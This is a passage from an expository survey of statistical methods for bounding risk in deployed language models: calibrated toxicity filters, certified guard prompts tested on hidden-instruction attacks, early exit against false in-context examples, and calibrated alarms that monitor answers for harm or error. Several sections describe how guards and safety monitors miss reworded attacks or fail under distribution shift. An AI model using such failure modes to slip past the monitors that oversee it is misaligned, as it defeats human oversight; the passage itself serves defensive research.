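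Chen and colleagues' 2025 method calibrates a toxicity classifier against human ratings. The system generates several replies and discards those that the classifier scores above a threshold. The method uses rated examples to set a threshold that keeps the CVaR of the human ratings below the limit, so the classifier's scale doesn't matter. In tests with Llama 2 7B, the limit held on new prompts even when the correlation between the classifier and the ratings was only 0.57. When the two agreed less, the system had to generate more replies to find an acceptable one. However, the "human" ratings came from the Detoxify model, and the classifier was a copy of Detoxify retrained on a biased sample, so the test did not include the disagreements among real raters.

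Neither adjustment helps users whose requests resemble nothing in the calibration set. The frequency of such requests in the old population is zero, so they have no finite importance weight, and rejection sampling can only select from existing examples. If the shop calibrated its assistant on complaints in English, it has no evidence about complaints in Polish. Zollo and colleagues see no clear way to give a useful bound when the population can change arbitrarily and there is no data from the new one.

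An alternative is to adjust the system while it runs. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) update the toxicity threshold after every reply, an approach related to conformal risk control. The threshold becomes stricter after a very toxic reply and relaxes after a run of harmless ones. They prove that, even if an adversary chooses the requests, the CVaR of all replies so far exceeds the target by at most an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T replies.

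In tests with Llama 3.2 3B, the adaptive method kept CVaR close to the target of 0.1 as the available replies became more toxic. A fixed threshold also kept CVaR below the target, but it discarded more replies than necessary. The adaptive method needs a reliable toxicity rating after each reply, and few services could afford to have people provide them. It also gives no guarantee for the first users after a sudden change.

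### Certified prompts for guard models

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of prompt selection on a newer model in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*. They used general-purpose models as guard classifiers that answer only "block" or "allow". Without logits, the developer has no score to compare with a threshold and can adjust only the prompt. The aim is to let through as many harmless inputs as possible while keeping the risk, defined as the share of attacks that the guard misses, within a set limit.

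The simpler method follows Learn Then Test. A program writes 20 prompts using separate training data, and an exact binomial bound with the Bonferroni correction removes the unsafe ones. The developer then picks the remaining prompt that lets through the most harmless inputs. In four of 12 settings, no prompt passed, partly because the calibration sets were small. One set had only 149 attacks, so a prompt could miss at most five of them (3.4%) to be certified at a limit of 10%.

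Their other method, CRISP, uses the results to write better prompts. A model rewrites a failing prompt to catch the kinds of attack it missed in the training data, and a passing prompt to block fewer harmless inputs. Repeated feedback from the calibration set could produce prompts that fit that sample too closely, and the Bonferroni correction assumes a list of prompts fixed in advance. CRISP therefore computes a bound on the training data first and consults the calibration set only if that bound meets the limit. It then either confirms that the calibration data support the training figure or gives a rounded estimate, and it stops after a fixed number of these estimates.

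The table shows results for GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on BIPIA, a set of documents, some of which contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system. The confidence level was 90%.

| Guard prompt | Attacks missed | Harmless documents allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original prompt | 38% | 93% |
| Best average accuracy, found by the optimiser GEPA | 40% | 95% |
| Fixed list of 20, limit of 10% or 20% | none certified | – |
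| Fixed list of 20, limit of 30% | 17% | 86% |
| CRISP, limit of 10% | 1% | 78% |
| CRISP, limit of 20% | 14% | 85% |
| CRISP, limit of 30% | 18% | 89% |

GEPA's prompt allowed the most harmless documents but missed slightly more attacks than the original prompt. CRISP found a certified prompt in all 12 settings, though at the strictest limit here its prompt blocked more than a fifth of harmless documents.

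Jawad and colleagues also repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random splits of the data, with the older GPT-4o mini as the guard. All 49 prompts certified to miss at most 20% of attacks stayed within that limit on new data, as did all 50 certified at 30%. The guard missed an average of 9% and 15% of attacks, respectively, about half of what the limits allowed, so the method is conservative and probably blocks some harmless inputs unnecessarily.

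Those tests used new attacks of the same kind as the calibration attacks. A real attacker can reword an attack until it gets through, and the guarantee does not cover this. Jawad and colleagues tried up to 100 versions of each of 30 attacks against GPT-4o mini. With the CRISP prompt for a 10% limit, at most 7% of the attacks succeeded in any version, compared with 80% with GEPA's prompt. This is encouraging, but 7% of 30 is only two attacks, and the versions came from a prepared list rather than from an attacker who learned from each refusal.

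## Limiting the damage from false examples in the prompt

A tested prompt can still pick up false demonstrations after release, for example from users or from a search over past replies. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) measured the possible damage on eight classification tasks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's average accuracy was 69.5% with no demonstrations, 79.3% with eight correct ones and 52.8% with eight whose labels were systematically swapped. On the SST-2 film reviews, accuracy fell from 90.4% with no demonstrations to 47.4% with swapped labels.

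The model can evidently do the task, so it may compute the right answer before the false labels override it. If so, a control could stop the computation early or use the zero-shot answer instead.

### The layer at which false labels take over

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for the point where false labels take effect. They tested 11 open models on 14 text-classification datasets, with up to 40 demonstrations per prompt. Their main condition, permuted labels, makes every demonstration wrong in a consistent way. For example, a prompt might label every World article "Sports", every Sports article "Business" and every Business article "World".

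With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, scored 28 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. It scored 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower when only half the labels were permuted. GPT-J was copying the false pattern and not just guessing, since on tasks with more than two labels, its rate of choosing the permuted label doubled as the number of false demonstrations rose to 40.

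A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the hidden state. Normally, the model converts only the last hidden state into logits. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer:

logits at layer l = W · LayerNorm(h_l)

Here h_l is the hidden state after layer l, LayerNorm is a standard rescaling step, and W is the matrix that converts the model's final hidden state into one logit per token. The result is the answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no training.

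In GPT-J's early layers, correct and permuted demonstrations gave similar accuracy. On all but two datasets, the accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 of 28, a point Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer. After that point, accuracy tended to rise with correct demonstrations and fall with false ones. They call this decline overthinking.

The table shows average accuracy over the 14 datasets without the layers after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX.

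| Model | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted labels, late layers removed | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

GPT-J benefited most from stopping early, which recovered a little over a third of the accuracy it lost to false labels but lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points when the labels were correct. The other two models gained only 2.7 and 0.9 points, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.5. Overthinking also depended on the wording of the prompt. On SST-2, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers with only ten of 15 prompt formats.

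### Heads that copy false labels

Most of GPT-J's overthinking came from its late attention heads. Removing only the attention heads after layer 16 gave 47.6% accuracy with permuted labels, almost the same as removing those layers entirely. Removing only the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time, gave 38.0%.

Halawi and colleagues then searched for what they call false induction heads. An ordinary induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the same token, but these heads look for earlier inputs of the same class. If a prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", such a head attends to those three labels when the next input is "beet", and raises the logit of "sport". To find candidates, the researchers scored each head by where it directs its attention:

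score = S − D / (number of labels − 1)

S is a head's total attention to the labels of demonstrations from the same class as the input, and D is its total attention to the labels of the other demonstrations. With three labels, the head's score is S − D/2. A head with S = 0.6 and D = 0.2 scores 0.5, while a head that gives 0.3 to each class scores 0.3 − 0.6/2 = 0.

They chose the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of GPT-J's total, using only a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals. On that dataset, these heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. Setting the five heads' outputs to zero reduced the accuracy gap between correct and permuted demonstrations by an average of 38.9% across the 14 other datasets, while removing five random heads had little effect.

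Accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points on average, but by 6 points on the hate-speech dataset ETHOS. When half the demonstrations were correct, which is probably more realistic, removing the heads closed only 15% of the gap.

This kind of repair doesn't always work. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six open models of up to 8 billion parameters on prompts with eight demonstrations that all had the same label, such as eight labeled "cat" followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. In Pythia-1B, disabling the heads that most strongly promoted the wrong label did not reduce the error, and it made the model worse when the labels were balanced. Liu suggests that other parts of the model compensate for the disabled heads.

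Replacing the outputs of four attention heads with their outputs from a run with correct demonstrations closed 88% of the gap. That helps locate the problem, but a deployed system has no run with correct demonstrations to copy from.

Liu proposes the much simpler defence of putting one correct demonstration at the end of the prompt. This raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same demonstration at the start had no effect. However, the experiment measured accuracy only on descriptions of dogs, and the added demonstration was labelled "dog". The model may simply have switched from always answering "cat" to always answering "dog", which recency bias would explain. A test with descriptions of both animals would show whether this happened.

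### Early exit with a zero-shot fallback

Stopping at the same layer for every prompt gives up whatever the later layers add when the demonstrations are good. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, let the stopping point depend on the input:

1. Run the model on the prompt with its demonstrations. In the second half of the layers, read the label probabilities after each layer.
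2. Stop at the first layer where the most probable label reaches a threshold λ, and return that label.
3. If no layer reaches λ, discard the demonstrations and return the full model's zero-shot answer.

Suppose the threshold λ is 0.80 and "Negative" leads with probabilities of 0.62, 0.74 and 0.85 after layers 16, 17 and 18. The system returns "Negative" after layer 18 and skips the remaining 14 layers, where the model might have copied a false label. Wynn and colleagues exclude the first half of the layers because those layers often assigned high probability to wrong answers. They also apply contextual calibration because accuracy and confidence varied too much from layer to layer without it.

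High confidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer in the later layers either, so the developer needs labelled examples to choose λ. Wynn and colleagues measure the harm from the demonstrations against the answer the model would have given without them:

relative loss = loss of the system's answer − loss of the zero-shot answer

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a correct one has a loss of 0, the relative loss is 1 when the demonstrations make a correct answer wrong, −1 when they make a wrong answer correct, and 0 when both answers are correct or both are wrong. The average relative loss is the accuracy lost by using the demonstrations, so a limit of ε = 0.05 allows accuracy to fall at most five percentage points below the zero-shot level.

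Raising the exit threshold λ doesn't always make the system safer, because a later exit gives the model more time to copy false labels. This rules out methods that assume a stricter threshold is always safer. Learn Then Test works without that assumption, but the version used here requires losses between 0 and 1.

Earlier work on early exit met this requirement by clipping, which replaces every negative loss with zero. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, adding demonstrations corrects 20 answers, makes 10 wrong and makes no difference to the other 70. Accuracy rises by ten percentage points, so the average relative loss is −0.10. After clipping, the average is +0.10, so the system exceeds a limit of 0.05 even though it is more accurate than zero-shot.

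Wynn and colleagues instead rescale both the loss and the limit. If losses range from a to b, then

new loss = (loss − a) / (b − a) and new limit = (ε − a) / (b − a)

With a = −1 and b = 1, losses of −1, 0 and 1 become 0, 0.5 and 1, and a limit of 0.05 becomes 1.05/2 = 0.525. The average in the example becomes 0.45, which is below 0.525, so the system passes. The rescaling preserves order, so any threshold that meets the new limit also meets the original one.

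Rescaling the loss requires more data, because a gap of 0.05 on the original scale becomes 0.025 on the new one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single threshold with an average relative loss of zero on the calibration set needs about 2,400 examples to pass at a limit of 0.05 with 95% confidence. If no threshold passes, the developer can use the zero-shot answer, which has a relative loss of zero by definition.

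### Tests of the fallback

Wynn and colleagues tested the method on eight classification tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and news topics. They used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and a version of each with extra training to improve the answers from its intermediate layers. Half the prompts had correct demonstrations, and the other half had demonstrations with permuted labels.

The models appeared to have memorised several of the datasets, so the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary words such as "river" and "stone" and explained in the instructions what each word meant. The explanation probably matters, because when Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in false demonstrations, stopping early gave answers no better than chance.

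The average relative loss stayed within the limit for every model, task and limit tested. This also held when the share of prompts with correct demonstrations ranged from 10% to 95%, provided the calibration set had the same mix as the test set.

The ninth task was SQuAD 2.0, in which a model answers a question about a passage. Some passages contain the answer, while others contain only a plausible wrong one. This task used T5-Large, an older and much smaller model from Google, and the zero-shot prompt was the question without the passage. When an answer had several tokens, the system fell back only if none of them reached the threshold at any layer.

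The system used the zero-shot answer for 3.0% of questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of those with helpful ones. When it did so for a question with misleading passages, the zero-shot answer was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time.

The fallback is therefore selective, but it catches few of the errors. At a threshold of 0.5, the zero-shot answer would have been better on about 20% of the misleading questions. If that share is similar at the thresholds the method chose, the fallback helped in roughly a tenth of the cases where it could have. The grading is also uncertain, because the dataset has no correct answers to the misleading questions and GPT-5 wrote up to five acceptable ones for each.

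Keeping the negative losses also saved computation. On the classification tasks, with a limit of 0.05, the system ran an average of 53% fewer layers than with clipping. On SQuAD, it ran up to 81.8% fewer than with clipping. Neither figure is a saving over an ordinary run of the model. A fallback takes more computation than an ordinary run because the model processes the whole prompt and then answers again without the demonstrations.

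### Why an average limit can leave false prompts unprotected

The limit applies to the average over all prompts, so gains from good demonstrations can offset losses from false ones. If half the prompts contain false demonstrations, a loss of 20 points on those and a gain of 20 on the rest give an average relative loss of zero.

More generally, let q be the share of prompts with false demonstrations, r the average relative loss on those prompts, and g the accuracy gained on the others. The limit requires qr − (1 − q)g ≤ ε, so

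r ≤ [ε + (1 − q)g] / q

With ε = 0.05 and g = 0.10, the loss on false prompts could reach 0.20 if they make up half the total. If they make up a tenth, the formula gives a limit of 1.4. The loss can't exceed 1, so the guarantee would hold even if every false prompt spoiled a correct answer. The protection is therefore weakest when false prompts are rare, which is presumably normal.

Clipping gives more protection because gains no longer offset losses. If a fraction q of the prompts are false, the loss on them can be at most ε/q. With ε at 0.05, that limit is 0.10 if half the prompts are false and 0.50 if a tenth are. Wynn and colleagues found that even with clipping, the loss on the false prompts alone could exceed ε. To keep that loss to at most 0.05 when half the prompts are false, a developer using clipping would have to set ε to 0.025.

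Wynn and colleagues leave a separate guarantee for false prompts to future work, noting that the system can't tell in advance which demonstrations are false. But the developer knows which ones are false during calibration, having swapped their labels, and could require a threshold to pass on the false prompts alone as well as on the full mix. This would probably cause more fallbacks and reduce the benefit of good demonstrations. The guarantee would also cover only the kinds of false demonstration in the calibration set.

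The classification tests also do not cover the online shop's situation, in which only one of four demonstrations contains the old refund period. Each test prompt had either all correct or all permuted labels. Wynn and colleagues list prompts that mix helpful and harmful content as another subject for future work.

The zero-shot answer isn't always a safe baseline either. In Krishna Kumar's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 40.6% without demonstrations and 71.6% with eight false ones on QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing. On such a task, a limit set relative to zero-shot performance would permit very poor answers, and falling back to the zero-shot answer would usually lower accuracy.

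The fallback prompt must also keep any information the answer depends on. If the shop's system removed the current returns policy along with the old replies, the assistant would have to guess the refund period.

### Repairing an answer from the hidden state

A model can also give a wrong answer when everything in its prompt is correct. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) studied binding errors, in which a model attaches the wrong attribute to an item. Each prompt listed eight nouns, each paired with an action word, then gave 64 random tokens and one of the nouns. The model had to give the matching action. The pairs were new in every prompt, so the model couldn't have learned them in training.

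The researchers trained a probe to read the correct action from the hidden state and tested 16 open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Two models made too few errors to measure. On the prompts the other 14 got wrong, the probe found the correct action about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight listed actions. When the researchers changed only the noun in the query, the probe gave the action paired with the new noun about half the time, averaged over all 16 models, compared with 12.5% for a probe that merely picked an action from the prompt.

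Disagreement between the probe and the model is also a warning sign. Ravulapalli and colleagues scored each answer by the probe's confidence, making the score negative if the probe and the model disagreed. This score detected errors better than the model's own confidence did, raising AUROC by an average of 0.079. Its advantage over the entropy of the model's answer probabilities was 0.025, too small to distinguish from zero.

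They then used the probe to change the answer:

1. For each action, average the hidden states from training prompts where that action was correct.
2. On a new prompt, compare the model's answer with the probe's. If they agree, do nothing.
3. If they disagree, shift the hidden state in the direction that runs from the average for the model's answer to the average for the probe's answer.
4. Run the remaining layers and return the new answer.

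This test used six pairs and 256 tokens of distracting text. Accuracy rose on all eight models, by an average of 16.8 points. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 93% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 79% |
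| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 94% |

Shifting the hidden state by the same distance in a random direction repaired only 2% to 18% of errors, so the direction matters. The strongest models gained almost nothing, because the repair fixed few errors and spoiled nearly as many correct answers. The repair is also less useful than it looks. Because the actions come from a fixed list, a developer who trusted the probe could simply return its answer. The experiment is mainly useful as evidence that the information the probe reads can affect the model's answer.

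*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports the opposite result for hallucinations. Probes detected them, but shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction corrected 0% of them. The paper recommends pairing detection with a refusal or a search for the missing information. The results may differ because the binding prompt contains the answer, whereas a model that invents a fact may have no correct answer to recover. Ravulapalli and colleagues also aimed at a specific answer for each prompt, while the earlier attempts used one direction for all prompts.

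The developer can also insert the probe's answer into the prompt as text, just before the query. In a separate test of six models, this raised accuracy by 20.5 points on average, and by 40.7 points for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. It lowered the accuracy of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which was already at 94.1%, by 5.3 points.

Neither repair is likely to fix the shop's outdated refund period. When a later instruction in the prompt had replaced an earlier pair and the model answered wrongly, the probe found the right answer little more often than it would by chance.

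### Larger models and longer answers

Nearly all this evidence comes from models with at most 20 billion parameters giving answers of a word or two. A larger model isn't necessarily less likely to copy false examples. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that larger models followed swapped labels more readily than small ones did. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes earlier research in which instruction tuning made models follow swapped labels less readily.

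More recent commercial models vary widely in how much earlier wrong answers affect them. After two turns with wrong answers, GPT-4.1's accuracy on Nam and colleagues' spatial problems fell from 45.6% to 16.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 84.6% to 79.3%. But Claude did copy from its history in longer answers. In 50 attempts at each of five programming problems, it never produced a particular human-written solution. When its history contained that solution, it used the same approach in all 50 attempts on three of the problems. These solutions weren't necessarily wrong, but a model that copies this consistently could also repeat a bug.

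Early exit is harder to apply to long answers. Wynn and colleagues warn that a model writing a long harmful reply might be highly confident on only one or two tokens. Under the rule used for SQuAD, a single confident token prevents the fallback. They suggest averaging confidence over the whole reply, but this worked less well than the original rule in their SQuAD tests.

Overthinking may also occur with other kinds of misleading text. In a preliminary test, Halawi and colleagues added an instruction to ignore the task and output "none". GPT-NeoX did better when they stopped it at layer 20 than when they ran the whole model. The test covered only eight classification tasks, so it is weak evidence about attacks on a system that writes long replies or uses tools.

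A company that rents a model usually can't use early exit or probes, but it can generate one answer with the demonstrations and another without them, and send the case to an employee if the answers differ. Unlike leaving out one demonstration at a time, this can expose a mistake that two demonstrations share.

The number of false alarms would depend on how much the task benefits from demonstrations. Krishna Kumar found that when the prompt contained eight correct demonstrations, the model's answers matched its zero-shot answers on 89.8% of the SST-2 reviews but only 34.9% of the QQP question pairs. The check would therefore falsely flag about one review in ten and two pairs in three.

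## Stopping an answer midway with a calibrated alarm

A long answer can go wrong partway through, and a check on the finished text comes too late if the user has been reading along. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) scores the answer while the model writes it and raises an alarm when the score falls too low. It uses the same design to detect wrong solutions to mathematics problems and harmful replies to hostile users.

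### One threshold for the whole answer

The signal comes from a verifier, a second model that reads the prompt and the answer so far and estimates the probability that the answer is correct or safe. It gives a new score after each step, which can be a token, a line of reasoning or a reply in a conversation. If s_k is the score after step k and λ is the threshold, the alarm sounds at the first step where

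s_k < λ

Suppose λ is 0.40 and the first five steps of a solution score 0.95, 0.91, 0.72, 0.33 and 0.60. The alarm sounds at step 4, and the higher score at step 5 does not cancel it. The system can then stop writing, consult a stronger verifier or pass the case to a person.

For mathematics, the verifier is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, not just the final answer. Training one usually requires solutions with every step labeled, which are expensive to produce.

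Each step gives a correct answer another chance to set off the alarm, and these chances add up as they do when a developer tests many prompts. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 40% chance of causing at least one. Schirmer and colleagues therefore calibrate the alarm on whole answers. Only the lowest score in each answer matters, because the alarm sounds if any score falls below λ.

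### Conformal risk control

To set λ, the developer collects n answers known to be correct or safe. Let R̂(λ) be the share of them that a threshold of λ would flag, and let ε be the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, selects the largest λ for which

[n / (n + 1)] R̂(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

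The extra 1/(n + 1) counts the next, unseen answer as if it were a false alarm. If the threshold flags k of the n answers, the condition becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε. With 99 safe answers and a 5% limit, this is (k + 1)/100 ≤ 0.05, so the threshold may flag at most four answers. The developer finds the lowest score in each of the 99 answers and sets λ to the fifth-lowest of these 99 scores.

The next safe answer comes from the same population as the other 99, so if no scores are tied, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with theirs. The answer causes a false alarm only if its lowest score is among the bottom five, which has a probability of 5%.

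This argument also requires that raising λ never reduces the number of flagged answers. That is true here, but it was not true of the early-exit threshold, so Wynn and colleagues needed Learn Then Test. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the formula can select a threshold whose risk is close to the maximum.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so the rate for any particular set can be higher. With 99 answers per set, the true rate would exceed 5% for about 44% of sets and exceed 8% for about 9% of them.

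A developer who wants more assurance can use the kind of guarantee that Zollo and colleagues gave for prompts, which holds for, say, 95% of calibration sets. For this guarantee, Schirmer and colleagues choose the largest λ whose upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate is within the limit. This makes the calibration stricter. The threshold could flag only one of the 99 answers with an exact binomial bound, instead of four, and none with the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound that they use.

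The stronger guarantee also needs more data. At a 5% limit, conformal risk control needs at least 19 safe answers, while control with 95% confidence needs at least 59. With fewer safe answers than its minimum, each method can meet its guarantee only with a monitor that never sounds an alarm.

### Wrong mathematics and harmful conversations

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on two models' solutions to mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 26%. The verifier was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model. Another model, o3-mini, labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the reference. A solution that reached the right answer through a faulty step therefore counted as correct, and flagging it counted as a false alarm.

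They report the false-alarm rate, the power (the share of wrong solutions the monitor flags) and the detection delay (the average share of steps the model has completed when a correct alarm sounds). Both ways of setting the threshold met their guarantees for both models. Conformal risk control had more power than the high-probability version, as expected from its looser guarantee. On average, both flagged wrong solutions about halfway through.

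The limit on false alarms holds however poor the verifier is, but the share of wrong solutions caught depends on the verifier's quality. If the scores held no information, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag only 5% of the wrong solutions. Schirmer and colleagues tested this dependence by replacing the process reward model with a signal that needs no extra computation, the lowest log-probability that Mistral gave any token in the step. At a false-alarm limit near 30%, the process reward model caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while the token probabilities caught about half.

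The tests on harmful conversations show a similar gap. In one, people had tried over several turns to provoke harmful replies, and the guard classifier Llama Guard scored each conversation turn by turn. The power stayed below 0.8. The other test, FineHarm, used single exchanges and a small verifier that its developers had trained on data from the same collection to detect harm token by token. Its power was close to 1. The conversations differed as well as the verifiers, so the gap can't be attributed to the verifiers alone, but the mathematics test changed only the signal and also found a gap in that direction.

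A 5% false-alarm rate means that the monitor flags 5% of correct solutions, not that 5% of its alarms are false. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, of which 900 are correct, and the monitor flags 30% of the correct solutions and 90% of the wrong ones. It raises 270 false alarms and 90 true ones, so 75% of its alarms are false. If only 260 solutions were correct, the same monitor would raise 78 false alarms and 666 true ones, so about 10% of its alarms would be false.

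### Comparison with sequential tests

A single threshold ignores the pattern of earlier scores. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use the whole history, by comparing how likely it would be for a wrong answer and for a correct one:

M_t = p(s_1, …, s_t | wrong) / p(s_1, …, s_t | correct)

M_t starts at 1 and grows as the scores look more like those of a wrong answer. For a correct answer, the expected value of M_t stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability that M_t ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the alarm sounds when M_t reaches 20, and a correct answer of any length has at most a 5% chance of triggering it.

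The two probabilities are unknown, so a separate classifier for each step estimates f, the probability that the answer is correct given the scores so far. If π is the overall share of correct answers, then

M_t ≈ [(1 − f) / f] × [π / (1 − π)]

If f is 0.20 and 90% of answers are correct, M_t is 4 × 9 = 36 and the alarm sounds. If only 26% are correct, the same f gives an M_t of about 1.4, because a 20% chance of being correct is then close to average.

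Errors in the classifiers can break the guarantee. In Schirmer and colleagues' test, this version exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. Sadhuka and colleagues recommend a second version, which replaces the threshold 1/α with one calibrated on the highest M_t in each of a set of correct answers. That version stayed within its limits and had about as much power on mathematics as the single threshold with high-probability control.

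The single threshold raised alarms much earlier. However, each monitor's delay is an average over only the failures it caught, which favours a monitor that catches early, obvious mistakes and misses late ones.

Sadhuka and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. The table shows their results with a false-alarm limit of 40% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Power |
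|---|---:|---:|
| Verifier's scores, uncalibrated | 60% | 84% |
| Sequential test with a variant of the 1/α threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Sequential test with a calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |
| Single calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

On MATH, with a limit of 30%, the sequential test detected failing solutions after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for every alternative. Stopping those solutions early kept 86% of the original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens.

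The two papers may disagree because they used different verifiers. Past scores should help most when each score is unreliable. In Schirmer and colleagues' own tests, the calibrated sequential test had the most power on the conversations that Llama Guard scored, while the single threshold did best with the specially trained FineHarm verifier. A developer with a good verifier could reasonably start with the single threshold, which needs no extra classifiers.

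### Failures that raise no alarm

A monitor that never sounds has no false alarms, so it satisfies any limit on them while missing every failure. To limit missed detections, Schirmer and colleagues calibrate on answers known to be wrong or unsafe. Raising λ now reduces the risk, so they choose the smallest λ for which

[n₀ / (n₀ + 1)] R̂_missed(λ) + 1 / (n₀ + 1) ≤ ε

Here n₀ is the number of bad answers and R̂_missed is the share of them that the monitor would let through. With 99 bad answers and a 5% limit, the monitor may miss at most four. Collecting bad answers takes work when the model is good. If 90% of its answers are correct, a developer would have to check about 990 to find 99 bad ones.

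On MATH, this calibration kept missed detections within the limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms, especially for Claude. Schirmer and colleagues note that Claude's solutions are more often correct, but that alone shouldn't raise the false-alarm rate, which is calculated only over correct solutions. A more likely reason is that a strong model's mistakes are harder for the verifier to distinguish from correct work.

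Sometimes no threshold satisfies both limits. If the limit on false alarms requires λ to be at most 0.30 and the limit on missed detections requires it to be at least 0.55, the developer has to relax one limit or find a better signal.

Schirmer and colleagues say that sequential tests can control only false alarms, but Sadhuka and colleagues point out that swapping the two hypotheses would limit missed detections instead. The system would then accept an answer only after collecting evidence that it is correct. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) develops such a rule, which limits the probability of releasing a failed answer.

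Its guarantee weakens if the scores drift from their calibrated distribution. If each step can multiply the evidence by at most M and the distribution shifts by at most η at each step, the bound on false release after T steps rises from α to

α (1 + Mη)^T

With α = 0.05, M = 2 and η = 0.01, the bound is 6% after 10 steps and 36% after 100. A small calibration error therefore matters much more for an agent on a long task than for a short answer.

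### When deployment differs from calibration

Conformal risk control has the same weakness. Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the resulting error using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between two populations. If the calibration answers are independent draws from one population and the new answers come from another, the average false-alarm rate can exceed the limit by at most that distance. With a 5% limit and a distance of 0.10, the average rate could be as high as 15%, but the developer usually doesn't know the distance.

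Gao measured such a failure with probes that predict whether an agent is about to obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The thresholds were set on 100 safe cases and meant to keep the false alarm rate at or below 10%, with 95% confidence. On 75 new safe cases, the two main probe-based monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. If the new cases had come from the same population as the first 100, the probability of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been 0.17%.

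Another of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92, but with a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would cause too many false alarms to be usable.

As well as the incoming requests, the model itself can change, along with its retrieval system, its tools, the feedback from users and the rules on what to refuse (*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, 2026). Providers update models under the same name, so a developer may not know that the model has changed (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026).

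### Watching for drift

Testing the system every day and investigating each result that is statistically significant at the 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) instead limits the probability of raising any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

Other monitors similarly track the average error since launch. They compute a lower bound on this error that holds at all times simultaneously, and raise an alarm when the bound exceeds the original error rate by more than a set tolerance. This requires correct labels for the new answers, and most services have few of them.

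*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier's uncertainty as a proxy for its errors, instead of new labels. The method assumes that uncertainty won't flag many more correct answers than it did during calibration, unless it also misses enough errors to compensate. This assumption protects only against false alarms, so a model that became confidently wrong would satisfy it and set off no alarm.

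Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many from another model. In its basic form, their estimate is

error rate = judge's rate on unreviewed answers + (human rate − judge's rate on reviewed answers)

Suppose the judge marks 8% of 1,500 unreviewed answers wrong. Of 100 reviewed answers, people mark ten wrong and the judge marks seven. The estimated error rate is 8% + (10% − 7%) = 11%. An inaccurate judge doesn't bias this estimate, but a better judge makes it more precise.

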